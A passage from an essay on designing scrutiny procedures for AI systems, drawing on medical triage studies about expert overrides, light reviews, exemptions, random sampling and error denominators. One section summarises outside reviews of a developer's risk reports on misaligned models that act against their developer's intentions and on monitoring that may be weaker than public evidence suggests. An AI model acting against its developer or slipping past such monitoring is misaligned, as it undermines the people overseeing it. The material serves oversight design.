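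For downward override, the example's 21.6 lies between the figures from real departures, which were 1.8 in Michigan and 47 in the Netherlands.

### Changing the assumptions

To illustrate the private-information explanation, suppose the rule already makes the best possible use of everything the experts know. Their overrides are then no better than random choices. Adding 5% of the unflagged systems would find 0.6 dangerous ones for 44 needless examinations, or 73 for each dangerous system found. Clearing 60% of the flagged systems would release 10.8 of the 18 dangerous ones and save only 5.4 needless examinations for each one released. At B = 15C, the rule alone becomes the best of the four designs with a rule, and the design that lets experts both add and clear systems falls from first place to last.

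Real experts usually know something beyond what the rule covers, but they may still miss the same systems. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* states that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among cases that tested negative on the first. Suppose an expert working alone would pick out 15 of the 30 dangerous systems. If the expert's successes are independent of the rule's, 6 of those 15 will be among the 12 that the rule missed. If both rely on the same warning signs, perhaps only 2 will be. The expert is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, upward override leads to 22 needless examinations for each dangerous system it finds.

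Agreement between the rule and the expert can be useful. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, explain that when either of two tests can send a case forward, as with upward override, specificity improves if both raise false alarms about the same healthy people. Upward override therefore works best when the expert misses different dangerous systems from the rule but wrongly flags the same harmless ones. When both tests must flag a case, as with downward override, the effects reverse, and it helps if the expert recognizes the dangerous systems that the rule caught.

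An overseer can't tell whether experts know something the rule leaves out just by comparing their accuracy with the rule's. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows this with 3,617 emergency patients who had bleeding in the gut. Doctors' decisions about whom to admit had 99% sensitivity and 24% specificity. Admitting everyone who scored above 2 on a standard nine-item scale would have had 97% sensitivity and 43% specificity, so the scale was arguably better.

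Alur and colleagues then paired patients for whom all nine facts were the same and tested whether swapping the doctors' two decisions would change the number of errors. It did so in only 44 of 1,000 pairs, and in 42 of those it increased errors. The doctors were evidently using information that isn't in the scale, perhaps whether the patient takes blood thinners. An overseer could run the same test on pairs of AI systems that meet the same criteria. But if swapping decisions changes the number of errors in only 44 of 1,000 pairs, the overseer would need to know how a great many systems turned out, including ones that nobody examined.

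*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) adds that it is more useful to compare expert judgment with the best algorithm an organization can actually run than with the best imaginable one. The criteria used in AI oversight are crude, so this comparison favors leaving more room for judgment for now.

**Experts under pressure from developers.** Suppose lobbying leads the experts to clear 40% of the flagged dangerous systems instead of 15%, and to add half as many systems, both dangerous and safe. Downward override then misses 7.2 dangerous systems while avoiding the same 58 examinations, so its break-even point falls from 21.6 to 8.1. Upward override's break-even point stays at 7.3 because the dangerous systems it finds and the needless examinations it adds both halve, from 6 to 3 and from 44 to 22.

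Pressure therefore makes upward override less useful but can make downward override harmful. When B = 15C, pressure changes the best design from one with both powers to one with upward override alone. This assumes that pressure stops good and bad additions equally. If developers with something to hide are better at talking experts out of adding their systems, upward override becomes even less useful, though the worst it can do is waste examinations.

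**Fewer dangerous systems.** If prevalence is 0.5% instead of 3%, 5 of the 1,000 systems are dangerous. The rule and the experts are as accurate as before, but each dangerous system is now outnumbered by about six times as many harmless ones. Both break-even points therefore rise about sixfold, to 45 for upward override and 133 for downward. At B = 15C no design is worth running, although downward override nearly breaks even. At B = 50C the best design changes from upward override alone to both upward and downward override.

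If there is room for only 100 examinations, some of the 115 systems that the rule alone selects have to wait. If examiners take systems in random order, they find 15.7 dangerous ones using the rule alone, 14.6 with upward override, 15.3 with downward override, 20.5 with both powers and 15 using judgment alone. With this limit, upward override goes from finding the most dangerous systems to finding the fewest, because its additions push out flagged systems that were slightly more likely to be dangerous. Downward override alone uses only 54 of the 100 examinations. The two powers work well together because clearing harmless systems makes room for the experts' additions.

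| Situation | Upward override pays if B/C is above | Downward override pays if B/C is below | Best design at B = 15C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7.3 | 21.6 | Both |
| Experts know nothing the rule doesn't | 73 | 5.4 | Rule alone |
| Pressure from developers | 7.3 | 8.1 | Upward only |
| Prevalence of 0.5% | 45 | 133 | None is worth running |
| 100 examinations | Does not apply | Does not apply | Both |

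The break-even points don't apply in the last row because the overseer has already paid for the examiners and only has to choose where to send them.

### Adding a middle tier

So far, every system has received either a full examination or nothing. That is a harsh choice for the systems on which the rule and the experts disagree. In the original example, their combined verdicts divide the 1,000 systems into four groups:

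| Rule | Experts | Systems | Dangerous systems | Chance that a system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Keep | 54 | 15.3 | 28% |
| Doesn't flag | Add | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| Flags | Clear | 61 | 2.7 | 4.4% |
| Doesn't flag | Leave out | 835 | 6 | 0.7% |

Suppose a light review costs a tenth as much as a full examination. It sends 80% of the dangerous systems it sees and 20% of the harmless ones on to full examination, so its positive likelihood ratio is 4 and its negative likelihood ratio is 0.25. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how these ratios turn Pauker and Kassirer's single threshold into two, between which the light review is worth doing. At B = 15C, the single threshold is odds of 1 to 15. Dividing by 4 gives 1 to 60, or 1.6%, and dividing by 0.25 gives 4 to 15, or 21%. Including the cost of the review narrows the range to between about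 2.5% and 18%.

Both groups in which the rule and the experts disagree fall within that range. If the overseer gives those 111 systems a light review, then fully examines the ones that the review sends on and the 54 that both the rule and the experts picked out, it finds 22.3 dangerous systems. This requires 59 needless full examinations, and the light reviews take as much work as another 11 full examinations. Overriding directly in both directions finds fewer dangerous systems (21.3) and requires more needless examinations (82). The total work with the middle tier, including the light reviews, also fits within 100 full examinations. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a closely related arrangement, called "believe the extreme", in which only people with an indeterminate first result get the second test.

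The gain depends on the light review being reasonably good. If it catches less than about 60% of the dangerous systems sent to it, direct overrides in both directions do better at B = 15C. A short test of the system is more likely to reach that level than a second expert reading the same file.

With higher stakes, the best arrangement treats systems the experts add differently from those they want to clear. At B = 50C, the range for light review is about 0.75% to 6.5%, so systems the experts add should go straight to a full examination, and only those they want to clear should get a light review. This arrangement finds 23.5 dangerous systems with the equivalent of 100 needless examinations, slightly better than upward override alone. An overseer can thus keep much of the saving from downward override without letting anyone exempt a flagged system on judgment alone.

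Nobody has tried a middle tier with AI systems, but one Norwegian hospital introduced one and later removed it. Until 2009, Stavanger University Hospital had a single trauma team of 13 people and no formal protocol for calling it. It then added a team of four for patients who met only one of the weaker criteria, such as being over 60 or having been in a car that rolled over. Patients who met two such criteria got the full team, and the small team could call in the rest. Rehn, Lossius and colleagues (2012) report in *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* that undertriage fell from 28.4% to 19.1%. It fell most, from 61.8% to 36.4%, among patients whom no anesthetist had seen on the way to the hospital.

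Overtriage, defined here as the share of team calls for patients without major trauma, rose from 61.5% to 71.6%. But the average skilled staff time for each of those calls fell from 6.5 hours to 3.5, and the needless hours per major trauma patient fell slightly, from 7.4 to 7.1.

In 2018 a national plan made the hospital go back to one team. The weaker patient criteria, such as age, became discretionary, so they no longer brought a team by themselves and only lowered the threshold for calling one. *Changing from a two-tiered to a one-tiered trauma team activation protocol* (Thorsen, Narvestad and colleagues, 2021) reports that undertriage rose from 15% (18 of 122 severely injured patients) to 30% (31 of 102). Of those 31 patients, 26 met one of the weaker criteria. Thorsen and colleagues think that ambulance staff hesitated to call a 13-person team for an elderly patient who had fallen.

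Two changes in opposite directions at one hospital are better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, though other things changed each time. The hospital ran a training campaign along with the first change and altered some of the mandatory criteria with the second. The death rate also rose after the second change, from 2.5% to 4.7%, but Thorsen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the hospital's registry including fewer lightly injured patients.

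In the Stavanger figures, a severely injured patient counts as correctly triaged if either team came. Of the 183 major trauma patients in the first study's two-tier period, 108 got the full team and 40 got the small one. If only the full team counts, undertriage was 41%, well above the 28.4% before the change. The small team could call for help, so 41% probably overstates undertriage, but Rehn and colleagues don't report how often it called.

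*Effectiveness of a two-tiered trauma team activation system* (Abu-Aiada, Quint and colleagues, 2024) uses the stricter count and reports undertriage of 14.7% at an Israeli hospital, almost the same as Stavanger's in 2017. But the Israeli hospital's 41 undertriaged patients all got a limited team, while Stavanger's 18 got no team. The Israeli study also lacked a record of the response for a third of patients and had no single-team period for comparison. An AI overseer who adds a light review would likewise have to decide whether a dangerous system that gets only that review counts as caught. It does only if the light review can lead to a full examination.

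## Writing the override into the procedure

A clause such as "experts may depart from the criteria where appropriate" leaves open who may override them, on what evidence, with whose agreement, how fast, with what record and for how long. The table gives one set of answers for an overseer who allows overrides in both directions. Nobody has tested these answers on AI, so the last column describes what supports them in other fields.

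| Choice | Adding a system | Exempting a flagged system | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One qualified examiner | An examiner with no stake in the developer | Medical practice and a Danish trial for additions; mostly reasoning for independence |
| Evidence | A stated concern, helped by a list of prompts | A verified fact that the criteria don't count | The American field triage guideline; studies of bail and probation |
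| Agreement | Nobody else's | A second examiner, who reads the file separately | Arithmetic on invented figures |
| Time | Takes effect at once | Scrutiny goes ahead unless the exemption comes by a deadline | Reasoning |
| Record | A sentence or two | Full written reasons, before the exemption takes effect | Reasoning |
| Expiry | When the examination ends | On a fixed date, or sooner if the facts change | Reasoning |

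### Who may override

Trauma rules let the emergency physician on duty call the full team. Danish researchers Hasselbalch, Pries-Heje and colleagues (2019) tested giving nurses a broader power in *The Copenhagen Triage Algorithm is non-inferior to a traditional triage algorithm*, which compared two ways of sorting patients at two large emergency departments. In the new system, a score based on vital signs put each patient at one of four levels of urgency. A nurse could then raise the level by up to two steps or lower it by one, without explaining why. In the usual system, the nurse checked both vital signs and a chart of main complaints, and the more urgent result set the level. A coin toss decided which system each hospital used first, and the hospitals later swapped.

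The study covered 45,347 visits. Death rates within 30 days were 3.42% for patients sorted by the new system and 3.43% for those sorted by the usual one. The new system put 19% of patients in the two most urgent levels, compared with 32% under the usual one. Waiting times and admissions to intensive care were about the same.

Those two levels included 44% of the patients who later died under the new system and 52% under the old one, with specificities of 81% and 69%. Per 10,000 patients, the old system would have marked as urgent about 27 more who died and about 1,160 more who survived. The new system missed more of the patients who later died, but no more people died under it, so many of these deaths probably didn't depend on how quickly a doctor saw the patient, which makes thirty-day mortality an insensitive measure of triage.

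According to a summary of the trial in Abdullah, Grand and colleagues' *Meeting abstracts from the 7th Danish Emergency Medicine Conference* (2017), the nurses changed the level for 42% of patients, and 88% of the changes were upward.

The trial is good evidence that front-line staff can replace a long chart with their own judgment, but much weaker evidence that downward overrides are safe. Nurses lowered the level of only about 5% of patients, and the margin of error on the difference in death rates was about a third of a percentage point either way. If any harm fell only on the patients whose level was lowered, the trial could not have ruled out one extra death for every 15 of them.

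A Danish nurse also has nothing to gain from lowering a patient's level, whereas a developer gains much from an exemption. There is only slight evidence from medicine of how such a stake affects decisions. Physicians are reluctant to transfer patients when the hospital may lose revenue as a result. The case for keeping the decision away from the developer therefore rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. The developer's staff usually know the system best, so an examiner should question them, but the decision should be made by a regulator's staff or an outside organization.

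### What an outside reviewer can judge

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has already done some outside review of this kind, covering several parts of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considers the company's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) was low.

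The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight", but they could still judge whether the report's argument supported its conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They could also compare the internal report with the public one, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

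Jurkovic and colleagues couldn't establish whether Anthropic had missed something. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, and a report written with those methods can't settle the question. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. But if a developer can veto reviews, the public may never learn about the ones it blocks.

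METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The second finding is more useful for triage because it concerns whether a case met a criterion.

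That access came with redactions, so outsiders could check less of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to reveal that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. The assessment adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently.

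These reviews suggest that a reviewer needs more access to recommend exempting a system than to recommend an upward override. A serious doubt is enough for an upward override, and a reviewer can find a gap in an argument by reading the document. Exempting a system requires confidence that the document leaves out nothing important. An overseer should therefore accept an outside reviewer's advice to exempt a system only if the reviewer has seen the underlying evidence and the overseer can see it too, unredacted.

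### On what evidence

An overseer can let experts rely on anything they like, as the Danish hospitals did, or give them a list of factors to consider, as the 2021 American field triage guideline does. The guideline's "EMS Judgment" category replaced "Special Considerations", and Newgard and colleagues explain that most of the factors in the new category predict serious injury poorly. The positive likelihood ratio is 1.2 to 1.9 for an older person's fall from standing height, 0.73 to 1.8 for blood thinners, and 0.8 to 3.1 for existing illnesses. A ratio below 1 means the sign is less common among seriously injured patients than among other patients.

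None of these would make a good mandatory criterion, but weak signs can add up. Suppose 4% of patients are seriously injured. At the top of their ranges, a fall and the use of blood thinners each raise the chance to about 7%. If the two were independent, a patient with both would have a chance of about 12.5%, close to the 14% for a patient with low blood pressure. A crew member can notice such a combination without a scoring table. It is doubtful that these two signs add up, though, because a study of older ambulance patients found brain bleeds about equally common with and without blood thinners.

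Other factors are in the category because they change the care a patient needs. A pregnant patient may need a hospital that can also deliver the baby, even if the pregnancy doesn't make a serious injury more likely. If the crew suspects that a child has been abused, the child needs specialists besides those who treat the injury.

A criterion can move off the list. A blood pressure below 110 in older adults used to be a special consideration, but the 2021 panel moved it up to the vital signs that call for the highest-level trauma center.

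A list of prompts for AI examiners could have the same two parts. Weak signs might include a developer that has stopped publishing test results, or a model with modest capabilities but unusually broad permissions. Features that change the kind of scrutiny might include training on biological data, which calls for an examiner who knows biology. These are guesses, and an overseer would have to learn from experience which ones predict anything.

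Exempting a flagged system should require more justification than adding an unflagged one. Based on the bail and probation studies, an exemption should rest on a fact that the criteria leave out, and someone other than the developer should verify that fact. For example, a model may cross a compute threshold even though its developer trained it only to forecast the weather. A low score on a dangerous-capability test would not be enough, because a dangerous model can still score low.

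### With whose agreement

In the earlier example, the rule flagged 18 dangerous systems and 97 harmless ones, and an examiner cleared 15% of the dangerous systems and 60% of the harmless ones. Suppose every exemption also needs the agreement of a second examiner, who is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes.

| Exemptions need | Dangerous systems exempted | Needless examinations avoided |
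|---|---|---|
| One examiner | 2.7 | 58 |
| Two who agree | 0.4 | 35 |

The second signature keeps an additional 2.3 dangerous systems under scrutiny but also leads to 23 additional needless examinations. It is worthwhile if the net benefit of a needed examination is more than about 10 times the burden of a needless one.

But the second examiner helps only if they make different mistakes from the first, and people with the same training may make the same ones. The South African Triage Scale, for example, adds up points for vital signs, mobility and injury, and converts the total into a color. A listed condition, such as chest pain or a seizure, can then raise the color. In *Validity and reliability of the South African Triage Scale in prehospital providers*, Mould-Millman, Dixon and colleagues (2021) gave 102 ambulance staff 50 written cases each. The staff chose the right color in 56.5%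 of their answers, too low a color in 29.5% and too high a color in 13.1%. For cases that should have been red, the most urgent color for a living patient, 49% of answers were too low.

The staff agreed with one another about as well as with the answer key (0.71 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). They would have agreed noticeably less if their mistakes had been independent, so a colleague asked for a second opinion would often have repeated the error. Most participants had only basic training, and the study had no step for a senior person to change the color, so it tests the scale and not an override. It still suggests that the second examiner should have a different background and form a view before seeing the first examiner's.

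Much of the trouble in South Africa was arithmetic. Staff calculated the points correctly in only 42.6% of answers. Software can apply the criteria for AI systems, so examiners don't have to do the arithmetic.

A supervisor's signature is a weaker check if the supervisor reads only the examiner's summary. American probation officers needed a supervisor's approval for every override, and their overrides still made the predictions worse.

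With the same invented figures, the choice is closer for additions. One examiner reviewing the unflagged systems would add 6 dangerous ones and 44 harmless ones. If two examiners had to agree, they would add 3 dangerous systems and about 2 harmless ones. Letting one examiner act alone is better only if the benefit of a needed examination is more than about 14 times the cost of a needless one. For an overseer worried about catastrophes, the ratio would be well above 14, but for one dealing with milder harms it might not be.

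The number of people who read each file also matters. If five examiners each independently pick out 5% of harmless systems, and any one of them can order an examination, together they will pick out 23%. This problem hardly arises in a hospital because one physician is usually responsible for each patient. An AI overseer could likewise assign each file to one named examiner, or let each member of a larger panel add a small number of systems per year. Either approach would let a single specialist act on a well-founded worry, which the majority vote required for the EU panel's alerts prevents.

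### Deadlines

When an examiner adds a system, the addition should take effect at once, and any dispute should come afterwards. If the examiner was wrong, the overseer can stop the examination early and spend only part of what it would have cost.

The procedure for exemptions needs to specify what happens if the examiners haven't decided by the deadline. Going ahead with scrutiny is the safer default because it gives the developer a reason to make its case early and briefly. If the system were exempted instead, a developer could win by submitting more paper than the examiners can read. The drawback of the safer default is that a developer may face scrutiny only because the overseer was slow.

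The examiners have to be able to meet the deadline. Under the assumptions in the earlier examples, one person needs about seven and a half working days to review a file. Reviewing all 115 flagged systems would take a staff of 36 about 24 working days, or twice that if two people must read each file. Since the staff would have other work, a limit of three or four months seems more realistic than one month. A developer planning a release would know to apply well before it.

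### Written reasons

Because the Danish nurses gave no reasons, nobody can tell why they overrode the score. Abdullah and colleagues report that nurses tended to raise the level of patients with reassuring vital signs and lower the level of patients with worse vital signs. Perhaps the nurses noticed something that wasn't measured. Part of the pattern is automatic, though, because a patient already at the top level can't go any higher. The new system also left 2.2% of patients without a recorded level, compared with 0.1% under the old one. Unfamiliarity with the new system may explain the increase, but a looser procedure can easily lead to incomplete records.

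The record of an exemption should state which criterion the system met, what fact outweighs it, who verified that fact, and what change would end the exemption. Writing this down before the exemption takes effect makes it harder to invent a reason later. It also makes exempting a system more work than leaving it on the list, which is a useful bias if the overseer worries more about missing a system than about examining one needlessly.

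Requiring the same paperwork for additions would be harmful because officials already have reason to avoid making them. A sentence or two describing the concern is enough, since the examination will show whether the concern was justified.

If someone later changes the reasons, the overseer should keep both versions. METR (2026) did this with an earlier review of Anthropic's risk reporting, publishing the original and an updated review, each with an appendix on the differences. Somebody also has to read the records, because examiners may learn which phrases are accepted and repeat them.

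### Expiry

Reasons for an exemption go out of date. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because of their limited abilities, and an exemption on that ground would make no sense for a more capable successor. An exemption should therefore end when the fact behind it changes, for instance when the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or releases it more widely. The developer might fail to report such changes, so the exemption also needs a fixed end date.

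In medicine, old decisions can stay in effect when nobody has to renew them. Newgard and colleagues cite a study of six American metropolitan regions in which 36% of the triage criteria in use had either been dropped from the national guideline or never been in it. Those criteria were rules, not overrides, but an exemption without an end date could remain in use in the same way.

In the worked example, a single examiner exempts about 61 systems. Having one person review each exemption for renewal every year would take about 5% of a 36-person unit's time, and reviewing them every six months would take about 10%. A one-year term is a reasonable starting point for most systems, with shorter terms for those that could do the most harm. When the term ends, the system should go back on the list unless someone justifies the exemption again, because it still meets the criterion that put it there.

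An upward override should expire when the examination ends. If the examiners find nothing, nobody should be able to add the same system again for the same reason without new facts. Otherwise one hostile examiner could keep a developer under permanent scrutiny.

### Training the people who decide

A good procedure can't make a poor examiner accurate. American researchers have spent a decade trying to improve physicians' triage decisions with a video game, *Night Shift*. The player is a young emergency doctor who sees what happens to patients after a bad decision. In earlier laboratory trials, the game improved compliance with triage guidelines by 11% to 18%.

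Mohan, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Serious Games to Increase the Implementation of Trauma Triage Guidelines*, tested whether the game changed how physicians treated real patients. They randomly assigned 800 physicians at American hospitals that were not trauma centers either to play the game for two hours and then for 20 minutes each quarter, or to continue their usual education. Over the following year, these physicians treated 41,073 injured patients aged 65 or over, 1,738 of them severely injured. Physicians who played the game failed to transfer 49% of their severely injured patients, compared with 57% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 7 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 13 points.

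That amounts to about one extra correct transfer a year for every seven physicians trained. This is a real gain for a few hours of play, but the trained physicians still kept about half of the patients they should have transferred. The trial found no clear difference in deaths or readmissions, but with so few extra transfers, it was unlikely to detect one.

The game may also work differently from how its designers intended. They wanted physicians to get better at recognizing severe injuries. Mohan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2025), in *An Educational Video Game in Trauma Triage at Nontrauma Centers*, gave physicians from the same trial simulated cases. Undertriage was 22% among those who had played and 38% among those who hadn't. Most of the change came from greater willingness to transfer patients (an effect of 0.6 standard deviations) rather than better recognition (0.2). Overtriage, defined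 in both papers as the share of transferred patients with minor injuries, rose from 34% to 39%.

With real patients, overtriage did not rise. In a press release from UPMC (2026), the medical center where she works, Mohan takes this as a sign that the game may have improved diagnosis after all. She may be right, and the simulation had uneven participation, which weakens its results. Of the physicians who received the game, 87% completed at least part of the simulation, compared with 58% of the others. Still, the simulation measured recognition and willingness separately, which the real-world trial did not.

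UPMC also reports that physicians followed the guidelines best within 30 days of playing, and that the benefit then faded until they played again. Mohan suggests that 90 seconds of play a week might work better than 20 minutes a quarter, but this has not yet been tested.

If AI examiners respond in the same way, a single training course would have little lasting effect, and much of its effect would be on how readily they send systems for scrutiny. An overseer who wants only that can change the threshold in the written rule, which is cheaper and doesn't fade. Training is worth its cost mainly if it helps examiners tell dangerous systems from harmless ones.

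The same researchers made a separate puzzle game that concentrates on that skill. *Testing a Novel Deliberate Practice Intervention to Improve Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a pilot trial in which physicians played it in three weekly half-hour sessions while a coach watched by video. At each level they sorted ten patients in 90 seconds, compared two cases to work out what distinguished them, and then got feedback. AI examiners could practice on pairs of systems in the same way, but the method needs cases with known answers. Medicine has thousands of these, while AI oversight has a handful of public incidents and almost no confirmed examples of systems that looked dangerous but were safe. Someone would have to invent most of the first training cases, and examiners would learn the case writers' beliefs about danger, right or wrong.

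## Checking for missed systems and revising the rules

An overseer who examines only the systems that its rule selects will not learn what the rule misses. The invented overseer of 1,000 AI systems has a rule that selects 126, and examiners find that 30 of those needed intensive scrutiny. Another 10 dangerous systems are among the other 874, which nobody examines. The overseer's records therefore show that the rule has a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is 75%. Incidents will expose some of the 10, but if 5% of dangerous systems have an incident in a given year, as in the earlier example, the overseer will hear of only about one every two years.

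Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease from heart tracings, says it is closely related to a problem machine learning researchers call selective labels. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have cancer. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if they are typical of their groups, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan catches only 57%.

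A few cases can change the corrected figure a lot. If those 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected figure would have been 87%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after such a correction. One missed case among the women checked would have lowered that figure to 70%.

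### Examining passed-over systems at random

The remedy is to examine a random sample of the systems that the rule passed over. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long done this with tax returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that most IRS audits target returns that look suspicious, but about 15,000 a year are close to line-by-line checks of randomly chosen returns. The IRS uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to build the formula that picks suspicious returns. It does not build that formula from the targeted audits, which cover only the kinds of return that existing methods already pick.

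Henderson and colleagues used data from 2006 to 2014 to test other ways of choosing tax audits. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in plenty of money but gave badly biased estimates of total underpayment. Picking even a small share of returns at random greatly reduced the bias, though it couldn't guarantee an unbiased estimate.

**What a clean sample proves.** Suppose examiners sample n passed-over systems and find nothing wrong. If a share p of all the passed-over systems is dangerous, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

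p = 3/n

which is the upper 95% limit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this formula to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a new operation and may be tempted to think it has no risk. The table applies it to the 874 systems. The undertriage column assumes that examiners found 30 dangerous systems among those the rule selected.

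| Systems sampled, none dangerous | Upper limit on the dangerous share | Missed systems this allows | Undertriage this allows | Chance of a clean sample if the rule missed 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 87 | 74% | 70% |
| 100 | 3% | 26 | 46% | 29% |
| 300 | 1% | 9 | 23% | 1% |

The formula is slightly too cautious when the sample is a large part of the list. For a sample of 300 from a list of 874 systems, the exact limit is about 7 missed systems. But an overseer can learn almost nothing from a clean sample of 30, because a rule that misses a quarter of all dangerous systems would still produce one 70% of the time.

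Sampling unselected systems takes examinations away from selected ones. A team that can complete 24 full examinations a year would need more than four years to sample 100 systems and more than twelve to sample 300, even if it examined nothing else. If it set aside six examinations a year for sampling, it would reach 30 systems after five years, by which time both the systems and the rule would probably have changed. The team would find a dangerous system about once every 15 years with those six examinations, compared with 1.4 a year if it used them on selected systems. It would therefore find about 1.3 fewer dangerous systems a year in exchange for an estimate of how many it is missing.

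Light reviews reduce the work of sampling. Suppose, as before, that a light review takes a tenth of the work of a full examination, catches 80% of dangerous systems and sends 20% of harmless ones on to a full examination. Sampling 100 systems this way takes about as much work as 30 full examinations. Because the review misses a fifth of dangerous systems, finding none in the sample puts the upper limit on their share at 3/(0.8 × 100), or 3.75%, instead of the 3% from 100 full examinations.

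The overseer can also sample unevenly. Henderson and colleagues propose a method that gives riskier tax returns a higher chance of selection and then weights each result by the inverse of that chance, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Suppose an AI overseer reviews one in three of the systems that nearly met a criterion and one in 50 of the rest. A dangerous system found in the first group counts as three missed systems, and one found in the second counts as 50. This method concentrates reviews where misses are likely, but finding a single dangerous system in the second group would change the estimate drastically. Every system also needs some chance of selection, because the estimate can't account for misses among systems that are never reviewed.

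A random sample of AI systems is reliable only if the list it is drawn from is complete. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. If an agency leaves out a tool, deliberately or not, no sample from the list can include it. The overseer therefore needs other ways to find systems, such as checking purchasing records, and should publish how many unlisted systems it finds.

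Outsiders sometimes use public documents to identify a system that the rules may have missed. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a model of proteins, as a model with systemic risk. Its training took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, so it doesn't meet the compute criterion. The paper relies instead on other criteria in the law, including the unusual kind of data the model handles. Such cases can reveal gaps in a rule, but they can't show how many other models it has missed. An argument for designation is also weaker evidence of danger than an examination of the model.

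### Choosing the denominator

An overseer's error rate depends on which total it divides its errors by. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) covers 281,268 injured adults in the Canadian province of Ontario between 2009 and 2020. Of the 232,295 with minor injuries and no high-risk features, 28,494 went straight to a trauma center, an overtriage rate of 12.3%. But those 28,494 people made up 52.9% of the 53,870 patients who went straight to a trauma center. A provincial official could reasonably use the first percentage to call the system selective, while a surgeon at one of the trauma centers could reasonably cite the second to complain that most of these patients didn't need to be there.

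Hospitals often report overtriage as a share of arrivals or team calls because they can't count all the lightly injured patients. *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* explains that its hospital admits a large, hard-to-define group of lightly injured patients for whom staff seldom consider calling the trauma team. Including them would make overtriage look tiny. An AI overseer always knows how many of its examinations were needless, but it can calculate the share of harmless systems it examined only if it knows how many harmless systems exist.

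The choice matters even more for undertriage. *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients* (Lapidus, Bäckström and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,528 patients at a large Stockholm hospital that is not a trauma center. By the New Injury Severity Score, a variant of the usual scale, 849 had severe injuries, and only 19 of those got the full trauma team. The undertriage rate is 98% if the other 830 are divided by all the severely injured, but 24% if they are divided by the 3,427 patients who did not get the full team, the denominator that Lapidus and colleagues attribute to the American College of Surgeons. Counting a smaller team as a success too would lower the 98% to 57%, since 348 of the 830 got one.

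Even the 98% doesn't show that the staff were incompetent, because the hospital's patients had already been sorted once. Stockholm's ambulances take patients with obvious severe injuries to the city's trauma center, using criteria almost identical to those for calling the full team. The hospital gets the remaining patients, and more than half of its severely injured patients had fallen from a low height, which is not one of the criteria. Someone overseeing AI systems who measured only the second stage of selection could get an equally alarming figure from a scheme that works fairly well overall.

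Other Swedish studies also allow both calculations.

| Study | Missed patients | Share of the severely injured | Share of patients without the full team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapidus and colleagues | 830 | 98% | 24% |
| *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury* | 47 | 28.8% | 11.2% |
| Linder and colleagues, old criteria | 50 | 53.8% | 4.8% |
| Linder and colleagues, new criteria | 39 | 49.4% | 7.1% |

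The last two rows come from *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation* (Linder, Holmberg and colleagues, 2019), which followed five hospitals as they switched to new national criteria. Undertriage fell slightly as a share of severely injured patients, but rose above the American limit of 5% as a share of all patients who didn't get the full team. Neither change was statistically significant. The directions differ because the new criteria nearly halved the number of calls for a smaller team, almost all for people with minor injuries, which shrank the second denominator. A hospital could therefore lower its reported undertriage by the second measure if it called small teams for more people with minor injuries.

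*Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* objects to measuring undertriage against all severely injured patients, calling the method "highly debatable". It found that severely injured patients who got only a consultation differed considerably from those who got a trauma team, so many of them may not have needed one. That is a good reason to change the reference standard, but not to divide by a number that grows whenever the hospital registers more minor injuries.

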